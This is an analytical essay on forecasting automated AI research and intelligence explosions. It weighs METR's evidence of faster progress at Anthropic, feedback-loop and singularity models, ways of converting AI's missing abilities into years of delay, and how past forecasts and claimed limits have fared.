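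| Speed-up from one stretch to the next | Time until infinity | Date, counting from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 3.3 years | Early 2030 |
| 1.5 | 2 years | Late 2028 |
| 2 | 1 year | Late 2027 |
| 3 | 6 months | Spring 2027 |

The dates mark mathematical singularities, and superintelligence could come before them. If AI caused half of a twofold acceleration, the second row may be more accurate than the third. A larger doubt is whether the speed-up will repeat, because METR observed the pace about double only once, and a single doubling does not lead to a singularity.

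### How strong the loop is

Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages. AI systems with higher ECI scores provide more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort raises ECI scores further. METR's finding has different implications for each stage.

The evidence is most informative about how much labour an improvement in AI provides. Anthropic's scores rose by about two years' worth of ordinary progress, and Davidson would have expected such a large increase in labour to require much more. This is the main reason for thinking it much more likely that AI research will be automated early. That reason would be weaker if the labour increase turned out to be closer to OpenAI's 1.3 than to Anthropic's reported 12.

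The evidence changes Davidson's view of the second stage only slightly, because researchers may end up waiting for experiments. The table compares two assumptions about whether extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute, with compute for experiments staying on its old trend in both. In the middle column it partly can, as in Kwa's formula. In the last column it can't, and AI shortens the labour, which originally takes 55% of a project's time, but not the experiments, which take the other 45%.

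| Increase in labour | Progress if labour can partly replace compute | Progress if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 2.0 times as fast | 1.6 times as fast |
| 10-fold | 3.5 times | 2.0 times |
| 100-fold | 13 times | 2.2 times |
| 1,000-fold | 45 times | 2.2 times |

The last column describes a severe bottleneck, in which algorithmic progress can never become more than 2.2 times as fast. METR's central estimate, that Anthropic's pace has doubled, counts against this ceiling, because doubling the pace would require algorithms to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast unless experimental compute also grew faster than usual. The low end of METR's range, a 1.3-fold overall speed-up, would fit under the ceiling, because it requires algorithms to improve only about 1.6 times as fast. Davidson has always found a milder bottleneck more plausible, in which a lack of compute limits progress to several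 times today's pace. One year of data at twice the old pace is almost no evidence for or against that milder limit.

Some algorithms may also work only in very large training runs, so researchers could not discover or use them until training compute had grown. METR saw no significant bottlenecks for the next twelve months but was not confident. Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

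The third stage depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI contributed less to the acceleration than METR thinks, and no other input grew faster than usual, the same effort must have produced more progress than before. Davidson therefore argues that people who doubt AI's contribution should become more optimistic about this stage. Extra experimental compute is another possible explanation for the faster progress, and it would not make either stage stronger.

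Davidson updated only moderately towards an explosion because the evidence on the second and third stages is weaker. In an earlier version of the analysis, Davidson estimated that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even if no acceleration followed.

Naam (2026) thinks the loop is much weaker. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates, separately from his comparison of task lengths, that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that impressive gains on benchmarks bring sharply diminishing returns in real research, and that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources. Developers might need better AI just to stop progress from slowing.

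In the standard model, the strength of the loop is λ/β, the number of doublings of efficiency that eventually follow from one doubling of labour. At a strength of 1, the loop just sustains itself. At a strength of 0.2, five times too weak to sustain itself, one doubling of efficiency would lead to another fifth of a doubling, then a twenty-fifth, and so on, for a total of 1.25 doublings. At a strength of 0.1, the total would be 1.11. A loop this weak would make AI a useful research tool but would add little to the progress from people and new chips.

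Naam published his estimate on 27 September, almost six weeks before METR's report. One of his arguments, that there were no signs of acceleration, no longer holds for Anthropic. METR's finding should raise estimates of the loop's strength, but it does not show that the strength has reached 1. METR could not publish its estimates of algorithmic progress or its analysis of bottlenecks, which would help most in estimating λ and β.

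Evidence from the other leading companies gives some support to Naam's view. Tadepalli notes that Google DeepMind's results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic, yet DeepMind has largely caught up on public benchmarks. A strong loop at Anthropic should have widened its lead. This is only weak evidence, because DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models and a strong loop might take more than a few months to produce a visible gap. The evidence will be much stronger if Anthropic's lead does not grow during 2027.

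### Whether AI research resembles mathematics

People who expect the loop to become much stronger often point to mathematics. Language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI research will follow the same path because it rewards the same abilities. The models are extremely persistent and can connect ideas from many fields, which is how they have solved hundreds of well-defined problems.

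One objection is that models still show little ability to ask powerful questions. Patel replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. It may also matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the understanding it brings. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe produces a better model or a cheaper training run, so working through thousands of unglamorous ideas would be worth more to it than to a mathematics department.

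Patel's example is the transformer, which was introduced in 2017. Before then, many researchers had already identified its central component, attention, as a good way to pass information across long sequences. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining what was known. If many advances are combinations of this kind, a model that keeps trying combinations could find them sooner than people would.

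AI companies are giving their models much more of this work. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who use AI most went from using about $1,000 of coding agents per person per day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August, a rate of about $1.75 million per working year. The companies probably wouldn't spend so much on something useless, but these figures don't measure how much faster the researchers make discoveries.

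AI research is least like mathematics when ideas have to be tested. Checking a formal proof takes little compute, but checking a new training method usually means training a model. If each experiment takes 1% of a company's research compute for a week, the company can run 5,200 experiments a year, whether its AI proposes ten thousand ideas or ten million. If better judgement raised the share of tested ideas that work from one in fifty to one in five, the company would find 1,040 improvements a year instead of 104.

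As AI labour becomes cheaper, compute for experiments becomes the scarce resource, so judgement becomes more valuable. Epoch AI and METR found that models are weakest at this part of research. Patel's argument works well for ideas that a company can test in minutes on a few chips, such as faster training code. It works less well for methods that need large runs, unless small experiments predict the results of large ones. Better judgement and more reliable small experiments would both make scarce compute less of a limit, and AI might help with either.

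### Why a mathematical singularity needs ever-shorter rounds

The standard model assumes every gain in efficiency speeds up research immediately. In practice, researchers have to build and test a better AI system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity at a finite date.

Suppose every round takes three months. The first round doubles capability, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 16 and the fourth by 256. After a year, capability has grown 32,768-fold, and the doubling time has fallen from three months to less than two weeks. However quickly the gains increase, capability remains finite at every later date, because only a finite number of three-month rounds can have taken place by then, each with a finite gain.

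Under Ord's theorem, growth in such rounds leads to a mathematical singularity only if it meets two conditions. The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a limited period, and the gains must add up to infinity. The second condition is easy to meet, since the same small gain in every round is enough. The first is much harder, because generation times must approach zero quickly. If they are 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, a million rounds take 14 years and the last one takes about half a minute, but the total still grows without limit. There is then no singularity, even if each round brings an enormous gain.

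An example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985 meets both conditions. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years while people design them, and that AI researchers running on these computers then take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years

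The computers would be infinitely fast after four years. Real chips could not follow this schedule, because each doubling has required more labour and capital than the last, and factories take time to produce a new design. Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to be able to get arbitrarily close to zero.

If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months and finish after 45 months, as in Solomonoff's version. Every later doubling also takes three months.

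| Months elapsed | Computer speed without a floor | Computer speed with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 4 | 4 |
| 42 | 8 | 8 |
| 45 | 16 | 16 |
| 46.5 | 32 | 16 |
| 48 | Infinite | 32 |
| 60 | – | 512 |

For the first 45 months, the two versions are identical, and speed grows faster than exponentially in both. With the floor, growth then settles at four doublings a year, or sixteenfold, and there is no mathematical singularity. The final pace depends on the floor, so speed would grow fourfold a year with a floor of six months and 4,096-fold with a floor of one month.

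Ord expects a real explosion to look something like exponential progress at the pace of human research, then acceleration as AI shortens the rounds, then exponential progress at a much higher rate, and eventually a leveling off. The middle phases could still be a technological singularity.

How fast AI progress could eventually become depends on which rounds of improvement AI can shorten. Redesigning the scaffolding around a model can take seconds, improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's chipmaking machines could take decades. Redesigning scaffolding is unlikely to keep producing gains on its own, because it can improve a fixed model only so far. Lasting acceleration therefore requires shortening the slower rounds, especially the training of new models.

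METR's estimate does not show whether this is happening. The rate of progress can double because each round takes half as long or because each round brings twice the gain, and only shorter rounds could lead towards a mathematical singularity. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report how long each round takes, particularly for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

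## How a limitation is turned into a number of years

An ability that AI lacks pushes back a forecast date only if it will arrive after everything else the forecast requires. Suppose current trends lead to automated AI research in two years. A missing ability that takes five years to develop then causes a delay of three years, and one that takes eighteen months causes none. Forecasters have estimated these delays by measuring gaps on a trend, adding up the time for each missing ability, counting the breakthroughs still to come, and asking experts.

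### Measuring the gap on a trend

If AI's performance on real work trails its benchmark performance by a known factor, and both improve at the same steady rate, the delay is:

delay = doubling time × log₂(gap)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings that close the gap. A 33-fold gap takes about five doublings, because 2⁵ is 32.

| Gap | Doublings | Delay at 3.6 months each | Delay at 7 months each |
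|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 5 months | 9 months |
| 20-fold | 4.3 | 16 months | 30 months |
| 33-fold | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months |
| 133-fold | 7.1 | 25 months | 49 months |

The two largest gaps come from Naam's comparison of METR-based estimates with the tasks that agents complete inside OpenAI. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a gap of only a factor of two or three between METR's tasks and randomly selected tasks at AI companies. Naam's figures are for 80% reliability, where agents do worse, which may explain part of the difference. The largest gap in the table is about 50 times the smallest, but the delay it produces is only about five times as long.

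Eli Lifland reasoned this way for the *AI 2027* scenario. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explains that Lifland thought an AI that could do six-month jobs could probably automate the coding at an AI company. But METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real work, and the people METR timed were not the best experts, so Lifland required a horizon of ten years on METR's scale. This 20-fold increase adds 19 months at the forecast's 4.5-month doubling time.

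Nikola Jurkovic required only six weeks on the same scale. If doublings continue at a steady pace, Lifland's requirement would be met 29 months after Jurkovic's, yet both forecasters' models gave a median date in 2027. One reason is that the model allowed for each doubling to take 10% less time than the one before. With that speedup, the extra doublings Lifland required take about eight months rather than 29. A gap in task length therefore can't be converted into years until the forecaster decides whether doublings will get faster.

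The formula also fails if performance on real work improves more slowly than benchmark performance, as Naam argues. Ten doublings would take 36 months on benchmarks, at 3.6 months each, and 70 months on real work, at seven months each. Real work would therefore reach the threshold 34 months later, even if both started at the same level. The next table adds a starting gap of five doublings.

| Doublings left on the benchmark | Benchmark reaches threshold | Delay if real work improves at the same rate | Delay if real work doubles every 7 months |
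|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 months | 18 months | 49 months |
| 7 | 25 months | 18 months | 59 months |
| 10 | 36 months | 18 months | 69 months |

The number of years can depend even more on the required reliability. OpenAI's internal figures imply a doubling time of about five months at 50% success and, much less certainly, 19 months at 80%. Closing a 33-fold gap would take about two years at the first rate and eight at the second.

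A forecaster can also compare the overall pace of progress with an earlier prediction, without using task lengths. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. The scenario was published in April 2025 and placed the rise from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, that rise would start 11 months late and end 18 months late. At 75%, the delays would be 7 and 11 months. This method doesn't require a list of missing abilities, but it assumes that progress will continue at the same fraction of the predicted pace.

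### Adding time for each missing ability

Lifland gave more weight to a second method, which he and Jurkovic call "benchmarks and gaps". It starts with RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks that people worked on for up to eight hours. Lifland and Jurkovic extrapolated that AI would match the best human performance on these tasks in 2026. They then estimated how much longer it would take to reach a "superhuman coder". A company with this system could run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

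The table gives the median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The last column comes from forecasters at the company FutureSearch.

| Ability still missing after RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handling large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
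| Handling several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Low cost and high speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The largest disagreement is about work where feedback is infrequent or hard to get. FutureSearch's forecasters doubted that AI would soon learn to plan under those conditions. They noted that agents on RE-Bench checked their scores roughly ten times as often as human experts did. They also thought an AI would need memory to keep track of the changing wishes of dozens of colleagues.

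Lifland's estimate of six months for the same ability shows how much guesswork can go into a single entry. He estimated that removing one form of feedback, the chance to make many attempts and keep the best-scoring one, would set AI back by 1 to 18 months. Since this was only part of the feedback that real work lacks, he multiplied by 2 to 10. He then multiplied by 10–50%, because an AI that had passed the earlier milestones would already have closed most of the gap. He used OpenAI's o3-mini model to combine these ranges and accepted its result of 0.8 to 45 months. The median of that range is six months, but its long upper tail raises the average to about 21 months.

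Lifland and Jurkovic shorten the sums to get calendar time, because they expect AI to speed up the research that closes the gaps. In a simplified version of their calculation, AI makes algorithmic research 1.1 times as fast at the beginning and 8.5 times as fast at the end, and algorithms account for half of all progress. This reduces Lifland's 42.5 months to about 28. The original program contained an error that made the speed-up grow too early. Halfway through, it used a speed-up of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. With this error, the simplified calculation would give 22 months instead of about 28. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the error changed their full forecast by about nine months.

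Lifland's version of this model first gave a median of December 2028. In May 2025, he moved it to March 2030, mainly because he had underestimated how quickly further software improvements become harder to find. FutureSearch's version gave January 2032. Its overall forecast, which allows for factors outside the model, had a median of November 2033, according to *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*.

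A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objects that people are bad at judging which abilities a job requires, so new gaps appear once AI has crossed the old ones. The reply accepts the warning, since people once thought that chess required general intelligence, but argues that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the goal. Lifland allows only 13% of his total for other gaps, which seems small given that history. FutureSearch allows 20%.

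The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced these sums with a simulation of AI research. It tracks coding and research taste separately, so a weakness in either slows the simulated research instead of adding a fixed number of months. With Lifland's median settings, the new model moved the superhuman coder from January 2027, in the time-horizon version of the old model, to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes the five years to four changes:

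- a smaller speed-up from AI before it fully automates coding (about two years)
- slower growth in compute and staff (about one year)
- a limit on progress from the compute available for experiments (about one year)
- new settings, mostly for how time horizons grow (about one year)

Most of this delay comes from a more cautious view of how much extra inputs speed up research, and little comes from newly found weaknesses in AI. Although the new model is a detailed simulation, Lifland still used his own judgement to add about eighteen months to its date for an automated coder, moving it from late 2030 to mid-2032. He did so mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model and a possible shortage of data.

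Thomas Kwa criticizes this model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has 33 adjustable settings, and one of them, which controls whether longer time horizons get easier to double, can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's own model has eight settings and does not use time horizons. It treats a limitation as the share of research tasks that people still have to do. If AI can do a fraction f of the tasks, then:

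f/(1 − f) = (effective compute/E)^v

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation increases with more compute. Kwa assumes that AI does its share almost instantly, so when AI does a fraction f of the tasks, people's research becomes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. At 99% of the tasks, it is a hundred times as fast.

Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2 and starts with effective compute growing thirteenfold a year. At that rate, once AI does most of the work, each halving of the human share takes 5 to 14 months. Going from automating half the tasks to automating 99% takes 2.7 to 7.5 years. In the full model, automation also speeds up research, improvements get progressively harder to find, and compute grows more slowly after 2029. The model's median date for 99% automation is 2032.

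This result depends less on one uncertain setting than the AI Futures Project's does, but Kwa calls the inputs basically educated guesses and spent only about fifteen hours on the work. He also doubts that anyone can test the model on past data, since AI automated very little research before 2025. The model treats coding and research taste as a single skill, so it does not cover the case where taste alone falls behind.

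### When delays add up and when they overlap

If AI lacks two abilities, the delays add up when work on the second cannot start until AI has the first, or when both need the same scarce researchers and computers. If developers can work on both at once, the total delay is the longer of the two. For example, abilities that take three and five years to develop cause a delay of eight years in the first case and five in the second. If developers can do half the work on the five-year ability while they wait for the three-year one, the total is 5.5 years.

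Lifland and Jurkovic avoid this problem by defining each milestone to include all the earlier ones, so AI has to pass them in order and the times add up. In practice, a company would work on cost, large codebases and vague instructions at the same time. If the seven times in their table overlapped completely, the totals would fall to the largest entry in each column: 18 months for Lifland, 16 for Jurkovic and 18.3 for FutureSearch. The difference between Lifland and FutureSearch would shrink from 32 months to 0.3. These totals are too low, because each entry covers only the time left after the earlier milestones, but they show that much of the disagreement depends on how much the work overlaps.

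Even when progress on the missing abilities overlaps, a longer list makes it less likely that all of them arrive by 2030. If each has an even chance of arriving by then, independently of the others, the chance that all arrive is 25% for two abilities and about 3% for five. Abilities are unlikely to be fully independent, since a better training method may help with several. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore sample their gaps with a strong positive correlation, so that when one gap is easy to close, most of the others tend to be too.

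### Waiting for breakthroughs

Some critics think that what is missing requires a new idea, and ideas do not follow a smooth trend. A simple model treats breakthroughs as random events with a constant average rate. If one comes every m years on average, the chance that at least two have arrived after t years is:

1 − e^(−t/m) × (1 + t/m)

With two breakthroughs still to come and an average interval of three years, the median wait for both is 5.0 years. There is a 10% chance that the wait is shorter than 1.6 years and a 10% chance that it is longer than 11.7.

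| Breakthroughs needed | Average interval | Median wait | 10th to 90th percentile | Chance within four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 1.4 years | 0.2–4.6 years | 86% |
| 1 | 3 years | 2.1 years | 0.3–6.9 years | 74% |
| 2 | 2 years | 3.4 years | 1.1–7.8 years | 59% |
| 2 | 3 years | 5.0 years | 1.6–11.7 years | 38% |
| 2 | 6 years | 10.1 years | 3.2–23.3 years | 14% |
| 3 | 3 years | 8.0 years | 3.3–16.0 years | 15% |

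The history of the field is the best available basis for estimating the rate of breakthroughs. 80,000 Hours counts a new driver of progress every couple of years, such as training models to reason. But some of these breakthroughs might not have helped with the ability now in question. If only one in three does, the interval between helpful breakthroughs rises from two years to six, and the median wait for two of them rises from 3.4 years to about ten.

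Erdil's estimate implies a far lower rate. Before adjusting it upward, he gave a 10% chance that developers would find a learning algorithm as good as the brain's by the end of the decade. At a constant rate, this would mean an average of one such discovery in nearly fifty years. His estimate covers only one particular algorithm, while 80,000 Hours counts any method that drives progress. A critic who says "a breakthrough is needed" could mean either kind of discovery.

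The number of breakthroughs needed is equally hard to justify. In 2025, Kokotajlo found learning on the job and learning from few examples especially plausible as limitations, but was not sure that automated AI research required either ability. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI research needs no breakthrough, 40% that it needs one and 30% that it needs two. If breakthroughs take an average of three years each, the median wait is 1.6 years, compared with five years if two are certainly needed.

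The model also assumes that an ability arrives all at once. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) expects a flawed early version of on-the-job learning well before AI can learn on the job as people do, because companies have an incentive to release innovations quickly. The early version might already be good enough for AI research.

Breakthroughs can also bring a date forward. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), most scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research before 2028 involve a breakthrough that makes progress faster than the trend. A forecaster who adds time for breakthroughs AI needs should also allow for unexpected ones.

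### Asking experts

Patel's 2025 essay gives one of the clearest expert estimates of when AI will gain a particular ability. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. His example was a video editor who, after six months, understands an employer's preferences and audience. He compared teaching a model through written instructions to teaching someone the saxophone that way.

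The comparison helps explain why the ability is missing, but his reason for choosing 2032 was much weaker. He saw no obvious way to build such learning into current models, but seven years seemed to him long enough to find one, since GPT-1 had appeared only seven years earlier. This is an analogy with overall progress in that period and includes no estimate of how difficult on-the-job learning is.

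Patel also forecast an even chance that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and for this he used a closer analogy. He thought AI's use of computers was at about the level that language had reached with GPT-2, and getting from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken four years. But he thought computer use had much less training data, and even the seemingly simple idea of training models on checkable problems had taken two years to work out, between GPT-4 and o1. Readers can check these reasons, for example by looking into whether data for computer use is really so scarce.

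He expected the yearly chance of AGI to fall sharply after 2030, when compute could no longer grow so fast. If the 2032 date passes without AGI, the remaining wait could therefore be much longer than a year or two.

In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) added that developers were trying to train many separate skills into their models, which would make little sense if they were close to a system that learned as people do. This is reasonable evidence about what the companies expected, but weaker evidence about when such a system will arrive, because a company might train separate skills to earn money in the meantime or to help its researchers develop it.

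The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave a longer estimate in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview published in October 2025 as "AGI is still a decade away". He expected a "decade of agents" and described the remaining problems as tractable but still difficult. When the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked what would take so long, Karpathy answered, "Actually making it work." Experience with how long products take to become reliable is some evidence for such an estimate, but a round figure of ten years does not show how long each problem would take or which ones could be solved at the same time.

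Surveys average over many experts, but their answers depend heavily on the wording. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. Compared with a forecast of 2030, these dates imply delays of 17 and 86 years. A machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job, so AI's limitations don't explain the 69-year difference.

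The researchers also got very different answers depending on whether they asked for the chance of an event by a given year or for the year by which it would reach a given chance. *The case for AGI by 2030* cites another result that sounds much earlier, a 25% chance by 2032 of AI that does all tasks better than people. It explains the late dates for jobs by suggesting that respondents probably hadn't thought very carefully about the question. That explanation seems fair, but it applies to the early dates as well.

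### Three tests of a delay

A forecaster can overestimate a delay by counting the same obstacle twice. The trend in AI capability already includes the time developers took to overcome many earlier limitations. As 80,000 Hours notes, critics said that GPT-2 could not reason or show common sense, and many of these weaknesses disappeared within a couple of years. Anyone who extends METR's curve, which covers those years, and then adds time for each present weakness assumes that future obstacles will slow progress below the trend, although past ones did not.

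An extra delay for a missing ability is justified if the benchmark does not require that ability, or if it is much harder to gain than the abilities AI already has. On-the-job learning meets the first condition fairly well. METR's tasks are self-contained and, until late 2026, took people at most about 30 hours, so models could improve at them without learning from months of experience. Handling large codebases meets the first condition less well, since Lifland and Jurkovic found that longer METR tasks also involve proportionally more code. Lifland halved his estimate for that gap partly because of this overlap.

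Combining methods can also cause double counting. Lifland's time-horizon forecast already included a 20-fold allowance for the difference between METR's tasks and real work. Adding Naam's full 33-fold gap would move his date 18 months later at the recent doubling time. Only the part beyond the existing allowance should count, which is less than one doubling, or about three months. The same problem arises with breakthroughs. If past growth depended on a new driver every couple of years, extrapolating that growth already assumes that new drivers will keep coming.

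An ability can also be important in general without being necessary for automated AI research. The newsletter Interconnects makes a related objection to Patel's argument, questioning why language models should have to become more like people. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies could make up for poor on-the-job learning with very large stores of notes, frequent updates to the weights and quickly built training exercises. Pooling experience from all the copies of a model in use could make up for its need for more examples. These substitutes are most practical in AI research, where the company owns the records and can retrain the model.

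The test can also lengthen a forecast. Lifland and Jurkovic's superhuman coder must carry out experiments but need not choose them, although they expect the first one to have at least average research taste for the field. Their seven gaps therefore leave out much of the ability that Epoch AI and METR later found weakest. If the superhuman coder arrives first, a forecast for a superhuman AI researcher has to add time for research taste.

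The remaining test is whether faster research will shorten the delay. Kokotajlo expects new methods, including for learning on the job, to follow soon after automation greatly speeds up AI research. But if that automation requires the missing ability, the only speed-up until then comes from AI that assists human researchers. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI.

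The next table applies this to Patel's 2032 estimate, taken as mid-2032. The delay runs from mid-2028, when METR's time horizon would reach a working year if it kept doubling every four months. The faster rates begin at the end of 2026, and the mid-2028 baseline stays fixed.

| Assumption about on-the-job learning | Arrival | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary, research at the ordinary pace | Mid-2032 | 4 years |
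| Necessary, research 1.3 times as fast | Early 2031 | 2.7 years |
| Necessary, research 1.7 times as fast | Early 2030 | 21 months |
| Necessary, research twice as fast | Autumn 2029 | 15 months |
| Necessary, research three times as fast | Late 2028 | 4 months |
| Not necessary for AI research | Any date | None |

The 1.7-fold rate is the speed-up due to AI alone, and the other three are METR's range and central estimate for Anthropic's overall pace. If Patel already expected some acceleration when he chose 2032, dividing the remaining time by the full speed-up counts that acceleration twice and makes the delay too short. Some of the work also cannot go faster. Testing whether an AI has learned a job after six months takes six months, even if AI writes the code for the next version more quickly.

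## How past forecasts and past claims of limits have fared

Many of the dates forecast for AI milestones have passed, so we can compare those forecasts with what happened. We can test a claimed limit the same way if it specifies a task that AI supposedly cannot do.

### Forecasts that were too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, though interpreting their "six months" as 6 to 18 months would have worked well.

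| Question | Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | End of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd) | End of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | End of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | End of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
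| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% (most forecasters) | End of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd expected more progress than most people and still missed badly on both benchmarks. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points when scores were growing exponentially. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives 12% after two more years, whereas doubling every six months gives 64%.

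Some forecasts were accurate or may prove too high. Todd predicted $225 billion of revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, which he now thinks may be too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by this point. He considers his forecast of a six-hour 80% horizon on track, but his estimate for September was about three hours, so the horizon would have to double by the end of the year.

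An older study found the same bias over a longer period. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with the 38 outcomes known so far. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to the results AI later achieved.

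| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These forecasters did not underestimate technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured only a small fraction of what the forecasters predicted. Individual forecasters also did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, although many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly, which favours such a formula.

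Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found a similar split in an earlier forecasting tournament on AI. Participants underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Moving every predicted date earlier to correct the first error could therefore make the second worse.

Forecasts that looked only about a year ahead were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath, where the actual score was 40.7%. The median was also about right on the research tasks in RE-Bench, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, forecasters expected 60%, and Epoch AI later corrected the result to 72.6%. The claim that "almost everyone" underestimated progress is therefore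 too strong, although the clear misses were again too low.

Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 became outdated within weeks. On 14 January, when the best measured time horizon was about five hours, she predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance of less than 40. In February, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, so one more doubling in the remaining ten months would have been enough to reach her prediction. In March, Cotra raised her guess to more than 100 hours, which would require a doubling about every 3.3 months. METR's November tests, which used different tasks, put the best models at about a working week, well above her first forecast but short of her second.

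### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

Some claims about what AI could not do have fared worse than the cautious forecasts. Marcus argued in *Math is hard* (October 2023) that language models do not truly understand multiplication, however much data they are trained on. His example was a model that still made mistakes after training on 50 million arithmetic records. Nobody can score the claim about true understanding, because it doesn't specify a test. But as a guide to what models would soon do in mathematics, the argument was badly wrong.

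Most AI researchers also expected slow progress. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's model solved one in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw such progress. Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

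In August, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) tried to describe what AI still could not do in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* He called OpenAI's ten new results extraordinarily impressive, including one he had not necessarily expected to see in his lifetime. But he doubted that models were better than people at all aspects of mathematics, because models that good and that fast would have produced many more results. OpenAI released hundreds of results two months later. That removes his reason for doubt, though it does not prove that models now lead in every part of mathematics.

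In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that many regard as the most important problem in mathematics. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called this "truly, genuinely amazing", but added that Alpöge had guided the model for months and that AGI would not have needed him. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof should give people insight and that the AI proofs have not done so. Both objections may be right, but they concern the AI's independence and people's understanding, and the survey question was only about when AI would solve such a problem.

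It is less clear whether this success extends beyond mathematics. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, wrote that the system behind the October results could be a real step towards AGI or could work only where software can check the answers. OpenAI had disclosed too little about its method for outsiders to tell which.

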